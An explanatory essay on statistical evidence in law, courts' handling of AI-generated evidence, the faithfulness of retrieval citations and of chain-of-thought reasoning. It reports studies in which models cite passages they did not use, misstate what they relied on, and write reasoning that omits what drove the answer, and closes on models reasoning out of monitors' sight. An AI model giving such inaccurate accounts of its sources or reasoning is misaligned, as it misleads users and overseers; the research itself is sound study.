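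Critics object that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since we trust eyewitnesses only because they are usually right. Thomson replies that jurors need not be certain that they have a guarantee, and in a civil case need only think it more likely than not. So an eyewitness can give the jury a 70% chance of having a guarantee, while the bus company's share gives a 70% chance of being right but no guarantee. The distinction is consistent, but about 30 of every 100 verdicts against Blue Bus would be wrong on either kind of evidence.

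### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to the rival, the eyewitness would probably not have named Blue, but Blue's share of the buses would have been the same. This explanation does not require the fact to cause the evidence.

This explanation also does not show that courts should care. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* recalls the same authors' 2012 claim that an explanation of this kind could not by itself vindicate the law's attitude, and it uses "knowledge-fetishism" for the idea that the law should value knowledge for its own sake. The paper's practical argument is about incentives. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 spectators in a stadium climbed the fence without paying. If a court would find against any spectator on that figure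 alone, then John, one of the spectators, will be liable whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. A guard who watches the fence does give him a reason, because the guard's evidence depends on what John does.

The argument fits the buses less well, because there the bad incentive falls on the company that the statistic protects. Suppose unidentified buses cause 100 accidents a year, 70 of them Blue's. A court that goes by the companies' shares will make Blue pay for all 100. Blue then saves the full cost of every accident it prevents, so it has a strong reason to train its drivers. The rival pays for none of its 30 accidents, so it would save nothing by preventing them. If the court instead had an eyewitness to each accident who was right 70 percent of the time, and always believed her, the rival would pay for about 21 of its 30.

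The legal scholar Michael Pardo thinks that safety, not sensitivity, is the property that matters to the law. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against this proposal and remain sceptical about how far epistemology should determine legal policy.

### When a statistic is good enough

Some writers see no problem with finding against Blue Bus. Thomson expects that Michael Saks and Robert Kidd, who surveyed the mistakes people make about probability, would say that nothing needs explaining and that Mrs Smith should win. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) questions whether epistemic reasons unrelated to accuracy can show that statistics are not enough to establish legal responsibility.

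The argument for relying on the statistics is accuracy. If all 100 victims sue Blue, a court that always finds for them makes 30 mistakes, while a court that always dismisses their claims makes 70. Courts have sometimes accepted this reasoning. In 1980 a Michigan appeals court ruled against Hertz over damage from a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

But the number of mistakes doesn't show who bears them. The first policy makes Blue pay for all of its rival's accidents, while the second leaves the victims of Blue's accidents with nothing. Someone who thinks these outcomes are equally bad should prefer the policy with fewer mistakes, at least until that policy's effect on the rival's driving causes more accidents.

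### A model that names the usual answer

Suppose a cyclist asks a chatbot which company's bus hit her last night. The model has no report of the accident, but it answers "It was a Blue Bus vehicle" because most texts about the town's buses mention that company. It would have given the same answer if the rival's bus had hit her, so the answer is not sensitive. On Thomson's account, the answer is no better connected to the accident than the company's share of the buses is.

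On the view that statistics can be good enough, the model's answer may still help the cyclist decide which company to write to first. But the model's statistic describes patterns in text rather than accident rates. If newspapers write more about Blue because its head office is in town, the model may name Blue more confidently than Blue's share of accidents justifies.

The answer could also mislead a cyclist who already knows that Blue runs 70% of the buses. If she treats the chatbot as an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time, she will raise her estimate to about 84%, although she has learned nothing new.

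Thomson's lottery example shows the problem with stating such an answer without qualification. Suppose Alfred tells Bert "I know you are going to lose", and Bert throws his tickets away. Bert already knew the odds, so he assumed Alfred had inside information, and he can complain even if his tickets lose. The cyclist could make the same complaint about whoever designed the chatbot to answer so confidently. If it had answered "Most buses in the town are Blue's", she would have learned just as much, with no suggestion that anyone had information about her accident.

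An answer based on past cases can pass Thomson's test. If the training text contained many reports of Blue's drivers falling asleep after double shifts, those reports would point to a possible cause of last night's accident, as the party at Red Cab does. This would help the cyclist only if the reports had influenced the answer, and she can't tell from the sentence on her screen whether they did.

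### How courts admit photographs

American courts admit photographs by two main routes. In the first, a witness who knows the scene testifies that the picture shows it fairly and accurately. She need not have taken the picture or know how the camera worked. The picture illustrates her testimony, and the other side's lawyer can question her about it. Courts can admit a sketch in the same way, so this route gives photographs no advantage over drawings.

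The second route covers events that nobody saw. If a security camera films a burglary in an empty shop, no witness can say from memory that the film is accurate. Under the "silent witness" theory, the party offering the film instead shows that the process that made it is reliable, perhaps by calling someone to explain how the camera worked and how the shop stored its recordings. The film is then evidence in its own right. The closest provision in the federal rules is Rule 901(b)(9), which concerns a process or system that "produces an accurate result".

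In Walton's terms, the first route makes the court rely on somebody's beliefs about the scene, while the second is meant to avoid this. Generated images make the first route riskier. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, warns that a person with knowledge may sincerely believe a deepfake is genuine. For example, someone who was at a road junction might confirm that a picture of it is accurate without noticing that software had added a car.

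The committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, chaired by Judge Furman, has a draft rule ready for evidence alleged to be fabricated by generative AI. The party alleging fabrication would first have to produce evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee does not think the rule is necessary yet. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had dealt with deepfake issues.

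### AI-enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*

In 2021 a bystander in Washington state filmed about ten seconds of a shooting on a phone. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders, and the original video was already in evidence when the defence offered an enhanced version. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the defence expert argued that the original had low resolution and a lot of motion blur. The expert enhanced it with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and ordinary editing software.

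Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the AI-enhanced video on 29 March 2024. A forensic video analyst had testified that it contained 16 times as many pixels as the original. Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules Against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* reports further testimony that the software had removed and added information and altered shapes and colours.

Extra pixels are not a problem in themselves. An older method called nearest neighbour enlarges a picture by copying existing pixels, so it adds no new detail. AI software can instead fill in likely detail, as the Samsung phone did with the moon. That detail is a statistical guess about this shooting, like the chatbot's answer about the cyclist's accident.

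The judge was mainly concerned with whether anyone could check the result. Washington uses the *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept a method. The program was popular with film-makers, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge took the relevant community to be forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. The court also found that neither the defence expert, other analysts nor the court itself could evaluate the program's results.

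According to Gizmodo, the judge described the program as using "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The judge feared the video would confuse the eyewitness testimony and lead to a "trial within a trial" about the software. These reasons would apply even if every added pixel were correct. But the decision came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts.

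### Proposed Federal Rule 707

Federal Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including when they rely on AI. It is less clear what happens when no expert testifies. In one of Furman's examples, the witness who presents a facial recognition match merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

The committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. The rule would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. The party would have to show that the output helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

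Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. According to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026), the Justice Department objected to the new rule itself because it believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

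Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule might encourage unreliable evidence, and others feared that it would help parties do without human experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, as answering that "the status quo already allows this."

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. Under the draft note, courts should also consider whether the training data suit the population in the case, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have had access to the system.

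The committee did not send this version out for comment. It planned to consult technology experts in the autumn, partly to find out whether any rule was needed. Rule 707 therefore remained a draft in December 2026, and federal courts were still applying the existing rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, so the rule may never take effect.

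### Causes, reliability and cross-examination

None of these rules explicitly requires a causal link. Courts come closest to requiring one when they refuse to infer a bus company's liability from its size, but the Hertz case shows that they don't always refuse. The silent witness route, Rule 702 and the draft of Rule 707 mainly require reliability, though Rule 707 would also require enough data and a reliable application to the case. A chatbot that named Blue Bus because the company was well known would have no data about the cyclist's accident.

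The law also values having somebody to question. Furman's committee calls the inability to cross-examine an AI system "a concern" and suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would go further. In the abstract of his article, which Solum (2026) reprints in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

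If a person had told the officer this, the rule against hearsay would generally keep it out of evidence. The committee thinks this rule probably does not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. Courts could still admit some of these statements under their existing framework for deciding which hearsay to admit.

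Cross-examination is partly a way of testing the other two things. A lawyer who asks an eyewitness where she was standing, and whether the street lights were on, is finding out whether the bus's colour could have affected what she saw. An expert can do some of this with a program by changing the input and running it again, but only if the other side has access to the program. The draft note's advice about access is therefore more important than it looks.

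Reliability is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds if a court measures it by a single error rate. The draft note would let a low error rate in validation studies make up for the lack of any explanation of how a system works. If Blue caused nearly all the accidents in such a study, a program that always answered "Blue" would have a low error rate, like the source that always says the bridge is open. Testing the program separately on the rival's accidents would show that it gets all of them wrong.

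## Answers drawn from retrieved documents

If the cyclist's chatbot could fetch the police report of her accident, its answer could depend on what happened to her and not just on which bus company is better known. Developers use retrieval-augmented generation to connect answers to the facts in this way. The answers usually cite the fetched documents, and readers assume that a citation shows where the sentence came from. That assumption is often right, but it can fail in ways readers cannot see.

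### From question to cited answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) describe a typical system in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens and put the page's title at the top of each one. For every question, a keyword search found 30 passages, and a second program ranked them by relevance. The top five went into the input of Command R+, a language model that Cohere had trained for this kind of work. The model predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then one with citations.

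Newer systems write their own search queries. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave 130 everyday questions to one such agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that could search again after reading the results. The agent typically found 12 different documents for a question, and its typical answer had 29 citation markers pointing to six documents.

Other systems write the answer first and then search for a document that supports it, so the document cannot have influenced the answer.

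### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues propose calling it faithful if the document was also in the model's input and helped cause the claim.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another stating that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is both correct and faithful. But the model probably learned this fact in training, so it might answer from memory and then cite the first document because it agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation is still correct but no longer faithful, and the reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases. If the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin",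 the citation is also incorrect, which a reader can discover by opening the document.

A document can also influence an answer without supporting it. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) examines models that answer questions about videos and cite regions of the picture. It describes one test that masks the cited regions to see whether the answer changes, and another that checks whether each region shows the object the model named. A model could pass the masking test while relying on the wrong object.

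### Planting words in a passage

Wallat and colleagues suspected that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. They had Command R+ answer real users' questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. Then they copied a few words of each answer to the end of another document and asked the questions again. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer, but now cited the Nixon passage along with two others.

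When the researchers planted words in documents from unrelated questions, the model cited those documents in 12% of cases. It did so in 57% of cases (273 of 476) for documents it had judged relevant but had not cited, and in 55% for documents it had cited for some other statement.

The researchers summarize this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is a share of the cases in which they had planted words and the original statement reappeared, not of the citations in ordinary answers. The model may also have taken the actor's name from the genuine passages it cited alongside the one about Nixon. The experiment shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

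In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage could gain a citation only if another passage lost it. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the input.

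Planting four words moved 14.0% and 14.8% of citations on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third Wikipedia set, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control condition without planted words. In one version of the test, they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, and the new answer cited those passages somewhere 79% to 90% of the time. This rate is not evidence of unfaithful citation, because the control figure was 100%, since they had selected passages that the answer already cited. In the main version, the control figure was zero, so the planted words caused the whole effect.

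They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did about three percentage points worse on the web pages. This isn't surprising, since the training didn't penalize citing the wrong passage. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. However, the agents were given five fixed passages and could not search as they had in training, so they might cite differently in normal use.

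Khan and Bhuyan mention a more charitable interpretation of the moved citations. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the cartoon summary contained the words of the answer after the planting, so citing it could count as following instructions. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation fits.

### Changing a date and asking again

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answers came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They looked for answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages. They replaced it with a false number throughout the passages and asked the question again. They concluded that the answer depended on the passages if the model gave the false number, and that it came from memory if the model repeated the original number, which was no longer in the passages. They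 discarded cases in which the model gave neither.

For example, after the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone in the passages, the model relied on them and answered that Apple released the phone on 29 June 1967. When they changed the start date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model cited two of the altered passages but still answered 1037, which it had learned in training.

They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Meta's Llama. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

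| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing about a claim's origin from whether it had a citation. These are small, older models, and the test covers only claims with a suitable number, so the rates for current leading systems could be quite different.

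In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, gave both the false date and the one from its memory, and questioned the source. The researchers had not planned for such answers. When the altered passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the model repeated that year but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be an error. Answers like this are arguably the most useful, because the reader learns both what the document contains and why to doubt it. Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

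The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time with changes of two to five years, 8.2% with the standard changes of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% with changes of 120 to 200 years. A model that answers from memory when a passage moves an event by two centuries may have read the passage and sensibly rejected it. The test therefore partly measures resistance to implausible evidence, and the smallest changes give the best estimate of how often the model ignores a believable document.

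An early version of the test gave much higher rates because the researchers had changed the text of the passages but not their titles. If a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" gave the year as 2029, the model could still read 2016 in the title, and the test would wrongly count that answer as coming from memory. The researchers found the mistake because human judges kept disagreeing with the automatic labels, which the judges had not seen. After the researchers also changed the titles and dropped questions that contained the date, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

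The test can also miss a contribution from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of these. Before the change, memory and passages agreed, so either one alone may have been enough to produce the original answers.

Deleting a passage would be a weaker test, because another passage or the model's memory could still supply the claim. Abbas and colleagues tried to identify claims that came from the model's memory by deleting one passage at a time and measuring how much less probable each claim became. Their method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

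When a model answers wrongly about an altered document, it is not always recalling the original fact. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that models reasoned less well about documents with fictitious substitutions, but that their wrong answers rarely matched the original fact. Familiarity with the original material had affected their reasoning without simply supplying the answer.

In other cases memory seems to replace reading. *The Library Theorem* (2026) describes a model that had to look things up in an indexed store. It was always right when the store held 500 items of unfamiliar numerical content, but its accuracy was 43% with the same amount of encyclopedia content, apparently because it answered from memory or kept writing when it should have read the page. Answering from memory does little harm if the memory is correct and the subject is settled history, such as the Seljuk Empire. It is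 more dangerous when the facts may have changed since the model was trained, for example if a well-known bridge reopened this morning.

### Why checking the text is not enough

Developers often check citations with a program that scores how well a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether such a program would give lower scores to claims that models made from memory. The program did no better than chance on any of the six models, even though they compared each claim with the passage that best supported it. Three other checking programs did little better.

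They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. This explanation is sound for ordinary citations. If the bridge is closed according to both the notice and the model's memory, comparing the answer with the notice can't show which one the answer came from.

But this does not explain the result of their experiment. The researchers had removed the true date from every passage, so the model had no agreeing passage to cite. The cited passages contradicted the claims, and the program did not detect the contradiction. A better program might, but it still could not detect an unfaithful citation to a passage that agrees with the claim.

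### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of citations inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model for the capital of Uganda twice, once with a document naming Kampala as the capital and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied some of the network's internal values from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation.

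Copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or prevent a citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. An early part of the network seems to mark that a name in the question also appears in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, though one might expect them to show signs that the model had taken the answer from the document.

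When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the parts of the network that favoured citing by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared and the answers hardly changed. They suggest that the model can produce citations and answers through parallel processes. If so, it could cite a document whether or not the answer came from it. But they studied one model, mostly with a single document, and did not trace how it produced its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than the experiment could show.

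A document's layout can also affect how many times an answer cites it. Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of documents that supported the same fact and rewrote one document in each pair in two versions, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer, but they could not establish whether it was more likely to be cited at all. When they generated answers again from the same inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a document changed. The most cited document is therefore not necessarily the one that mattered most to the answer.

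A model's internal states might one day help to identify faithful citations. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell recalled answers from answers read in a passage, and it scored up to 0.96 out of 1. However, they created the examples of recall by withholding the answer from the passage. An answer that the model could have got from either source is harder to classify. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also reports that internal states differ when a passage conflicts with what the model has learned, but this signal doesn't help when the two agree.

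### From the document to the fact

The model's answer that Apple released the iPhone in 1967 was false, even though it depended on the passages the model had read. A faithful citation links an answer to a document, but the answer is evidence about the world only if the document is also linked to the fact.

That second link can fail because the document was wrong from the start or has become outdated. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, warns that an agent that stored a result before it was retracted will retrieve it "with full confidence". An agent that condenses its notes may also turn a cautious finding into a definite one.

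A retrieved document may itself be the work of a machine. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) evaluates research systems in which several agents pass information and citations to one another. It compares each agent's output with that agent's input, and assumes that the input is faithful to the original sources. An agent could therefore do its own job perfectly and still repeat an earlier agent's mistake.

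Suppose a travel website has a chatbot write its daily report on whether a bridge is open from memory. A second chatbot could then retrieve the report, restate it and cite it faithfully. The answer's only causal link to the bridge would be through old closures described in the first chatbot's training text, but a driver who saw today's date on the report might assume it was based on the bridge's current state.

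A fault in either link can make an answer much weaker evidence. Suppose the road authority's notice is right on 95% of days when the bridge is closed and 95% of days when it is open. If a model always restates the notice, its answer "closed" has a likelihood ratio of 19. If the model instead answers "closed" from memory 8% of the time, whatever the notice says, the ratio falls to about 7.6. If the model always restates the notice but the authority is slow to update it, so that it lists the bridge as closed on 30% of open days instead of 5%, the ratio falls to about 3.2. Perfectly faithful citations would not fix this larger problem, and the substitution test could not detect it.

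### When the reader opens the source

*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three functions of citations: they let readers verify claims, give credit, and show where information came from. An unfaithful citation misleads readers about where the answer came from, but they can still use it to verify the answer if the cited source supports it. A driver who opens the road authority's notice and reads that the bridge is closed today has good evidence of the closure, however the chatbot arrived at its answer.

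Abbas and colleagues take the harsher view that a passage is "evidence lacking confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim it did not produce. This seems too strong, because the notice's connection with the bridge does not depend on the chatbot. If the model's memory were independent of the notice, agreement between the two would even add to the evidence. But that memory often comes from copies of the same documents the system retrieves.

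A better reason for concern is that the model may have picked the one document that agreed with it. Suppose the system fetches five notices, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If a notice chosen without regard to its content lists the bridge as closed, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. But suppose the model always answers "closed" from memory and cites any notice that agrees. If the bridge is open, at least one of the five notices will wrongly list it as closed 41% of the time. Finding that the answer cites a notice that does list the bridge as closed then has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. The driver could avoid this problem by reading all five notices, but few people would.

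Unfaithful citations are most harmful to readers who check for a while and then stop. A driver might open the notice on ten mornings and find each time that it supports the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot has been restating the notices, the driver has good reason to trust it on the eleventh morning. If it has been answering "closed" from memory, the ten matches show only that the bridge was closed on those days. The chatbot may give the same answer after the bridge reopens, and could even cite a notice that lists the bridge as open, as the models in the substitution test cited passages that contradicted their answers.

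It is not clear how often readers check in practice. *PaperTrail* (2026) notes that "little work has studied how experts actually use provenance cues".

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a system should name "model memory" as the source when an answer comes from there. That label would warn the driver to look at the notice, but the system would need a way to detect when an answer came from memory. The best detector that Abbas and colleagues tried mostly reflected whether a fact was in a model's memory, not whether the model had used that memory to answer. Even among the claims it rated most suspicious, at most 45% came from memory. A needless warning may do less harm than a misleading citation, but readers who see many needless warnings may start to ignore them.

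Another option is to have the model state what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested this on eleven leading models, using questions in which the user suggested an answer. To check whether the suggestion had changed the model's answer, they removed it and asked again four times. The models' statements about their reliance had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. GPT-5.5, for example, said it had relied on the suggestion in 55% of the cases where the suggestion had changed its answer and in 23% of the cases where it had not.

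Training four smaller open models on the results of such removal tests raised their balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. But when Zhou and colleagues tested one of the trained models on several kinds of supplied information, including retrieved passages, it was still wrong in about one case in six. Most of these errors came from mistaking an answer's agreement with the information for dependence on it.

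## What a model reports about its own reasoning and states

A chatbot that names the document it relied on is making a claim about itself, and its chain of thought seems to contain many more such claims. Suppose a chatbot writes "The notice carries today's date and lists the bridge as closed" in its chain of thought, then tells a driver that the bridge is closed. The driver can treat the quoted sentence as testimony about the notice. Most readers will also treat it as testimony that the chatbot answered "closed" because of the notice.

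Either piece of testimony can be false while the other is true. The answer may have come from the notice even though the notice is last week's, or it may have come from memory even though the notice is today's. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, just as a citation is faithful if the document helped produce the claim.

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, whereas people usually explain a decision after making it. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can be causes of the answer as well as reports about it. A chain can be unfaithful by leaving out something that affected the answer, or by including steps that had no effect. Researchers look for omissions by planting a hint in the question, and for steps that had no effect by deleting or altering parts of the chain.

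### Planting a hint

The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, once with an added remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C only when the remark is there, the remark affected the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes the general test as changing something specific in the input and checking whether someone reading the chain can tell that the change influenced the response.

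Using tests of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that prompts could bias a model's answers while the chain gave reasons that sounded independent of the bias. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints for reasoning models, which write long chains before answering, and checked whether the chains acknowledged using them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the models in that study often mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of cases, and sometimes in as few as 1%. In the remaining cases, someone reading the chain would have seen an argument for the answer and no sign of the hint.

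The test covers only cases in which the hint changes the answer. If the model would have chosen C anyway, the hint and its other reasoning may each have been enough to produce that answer, and the experimenter can't tell whether a chain of thought that omits the hint is faithful. This limitation matters because users often suggest correct answers.

A chain of thought that mentions a hint may still be wrong about the hint's influence. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly whether it had relied on a user's suggestion, its answers were only weak evidence. A "yes" had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, and a "no" about 0.6.

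### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors

To look for reasoning steps that don't affect a model's answer, an experimenter can stop the reasoning partway and ask for the answer, or insert an error, such as 7 × 8 = 54, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023 and found that a model's answer could be fixed before it had finished its reasoning.

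If a model's answer doesn't change after an error is inserted into a reasoning step, the result is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have corrected the error. The tests that altered dates in retrieved passages had the same problem.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined the two methods. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and measured the loss of confidence in the correct answer. If m is the lead of the correct answer's score over the best wrong answer's, their measure is:

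100 × (m with the original chain − m with the corrupted chain) / |m with the original chain|

If the lead falls from 10 to 2, for example, the result is 80. A result near zero means the corruption made little difference, and a negative one means it made the model more confident.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on matching brackets, drawing logical conclusions and solving school mathematics problems. In mathematics, Llama and DeepSeek scored above 96, which means their answers depended heavily on the chain of thought. On the logic problems, Gemma was right 99% of the time but scored −52.5, which means its confidence in the right answer grew when its reasoning contained an error.

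Corrupting a step had the largest effect 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, which in mathematics meant the fifth step of six. Corrupting later steps had little effect, or a negative one. Ye and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where reasoning ends and formatting begins. That is plausible, but corrupting a late step may also have little effect because the intact steps before it already contain enough to produce the answer. The researchers also removed all the text after the corrupted step, so the score for an earlier step combines the effects of the error and the missing text.

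Basu and Chakraborty tested larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by deleting one sentence of the chain at a time and leaving the rest. They call a sentence necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer with that sentence alone. Their overall score is the rate of necessity multiplied by one minus the rate of sufficiency. Here are some of their results for judging whether film reviews are positive and for school mathematics:

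| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | Mathematics: necessary | Mathematics: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

They call reasoning "decorative" when no single step is necessary and the chain does not improve accuracy. In one of their examples, the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote that "slow" names a flaw, that the tone is critical, that extreme slowness is bad and that the reviewer is dissatisfied. The answer stayed "negative" when any one of these steps was deleted, and also when only one was kept.

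This result shows that the answer was overdetermined, but each step may still have contributed without being needed, like the legs of Goldman's table. One of Basu and Chakraborty's own experiments supports this reading. In three models whose steps had mostly seemed decorative, necessity was between 3% and 18% on reviews with a single clue. It rose to between 28% and 35% on reviews they wrote with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story.

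Deleting a sentence from a finished chain of reasoning also doesn't show how that sentence influenced later ones. In one medical case, an early step noted a high count of one type of white blood cell, and the eleventh step named the diagnosis. With the early step deleted, Claude Opus would still almost always give the same answer. But step eleven still contained the diagnosis, and the early step may have helped produce it.

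A comparison with no chain avoids some of these problems but has others. Kimi-K2.5 judged 79% of reviews correctly with a chain and 3% when told to answer in one word. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model cannot do the task without reasoning. But there are only two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half right, and a score of 3% suggests that the model mostly failed to give a usable answer.

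### Looking inside the network

The tests so far involve changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, instead changed the network's internal values. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those values into many features, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

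In one experiment, five small open models answered questions directly and then with a chain of thought. Some features were active at the answer in both cases. Removing these shared features from the direct run made the answer much less probable, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. So the direct answer depended on concepts that were also present after the written reasoning.

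Overlap between the two runs poorly predicted this effect. Of the cases with above-average overlap, 54% also had an above-average effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the features that mattered most never appeared in the written reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore resemble the model's internal processing quite closely and still omit what drove the answer.

Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the direct answer and the reasoned answer agreed, to avoid confusing faithfulness with the improvement in accuracy that reasoning brings. But the model could answer these questions without writing anything, so the test leaves out the problems for which written steps are most likely to matter. The test also shows only that the two runs share causes, not that the written words caused the answer.

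In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compare the earlier steps a model depends on at each point with the steps that logically support what it writes next. Reasoning chains with a larger mismatch tended to have greater uncertainty about the answer, but the mismatch was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the chain explains it.

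### Reasoning without writing

Models can also increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that better pretraining, measured by how well the base model predicts text, makes a model better at solving problems with no written steps, as do some changes to the network's design. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link with pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so on mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models did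 so on problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

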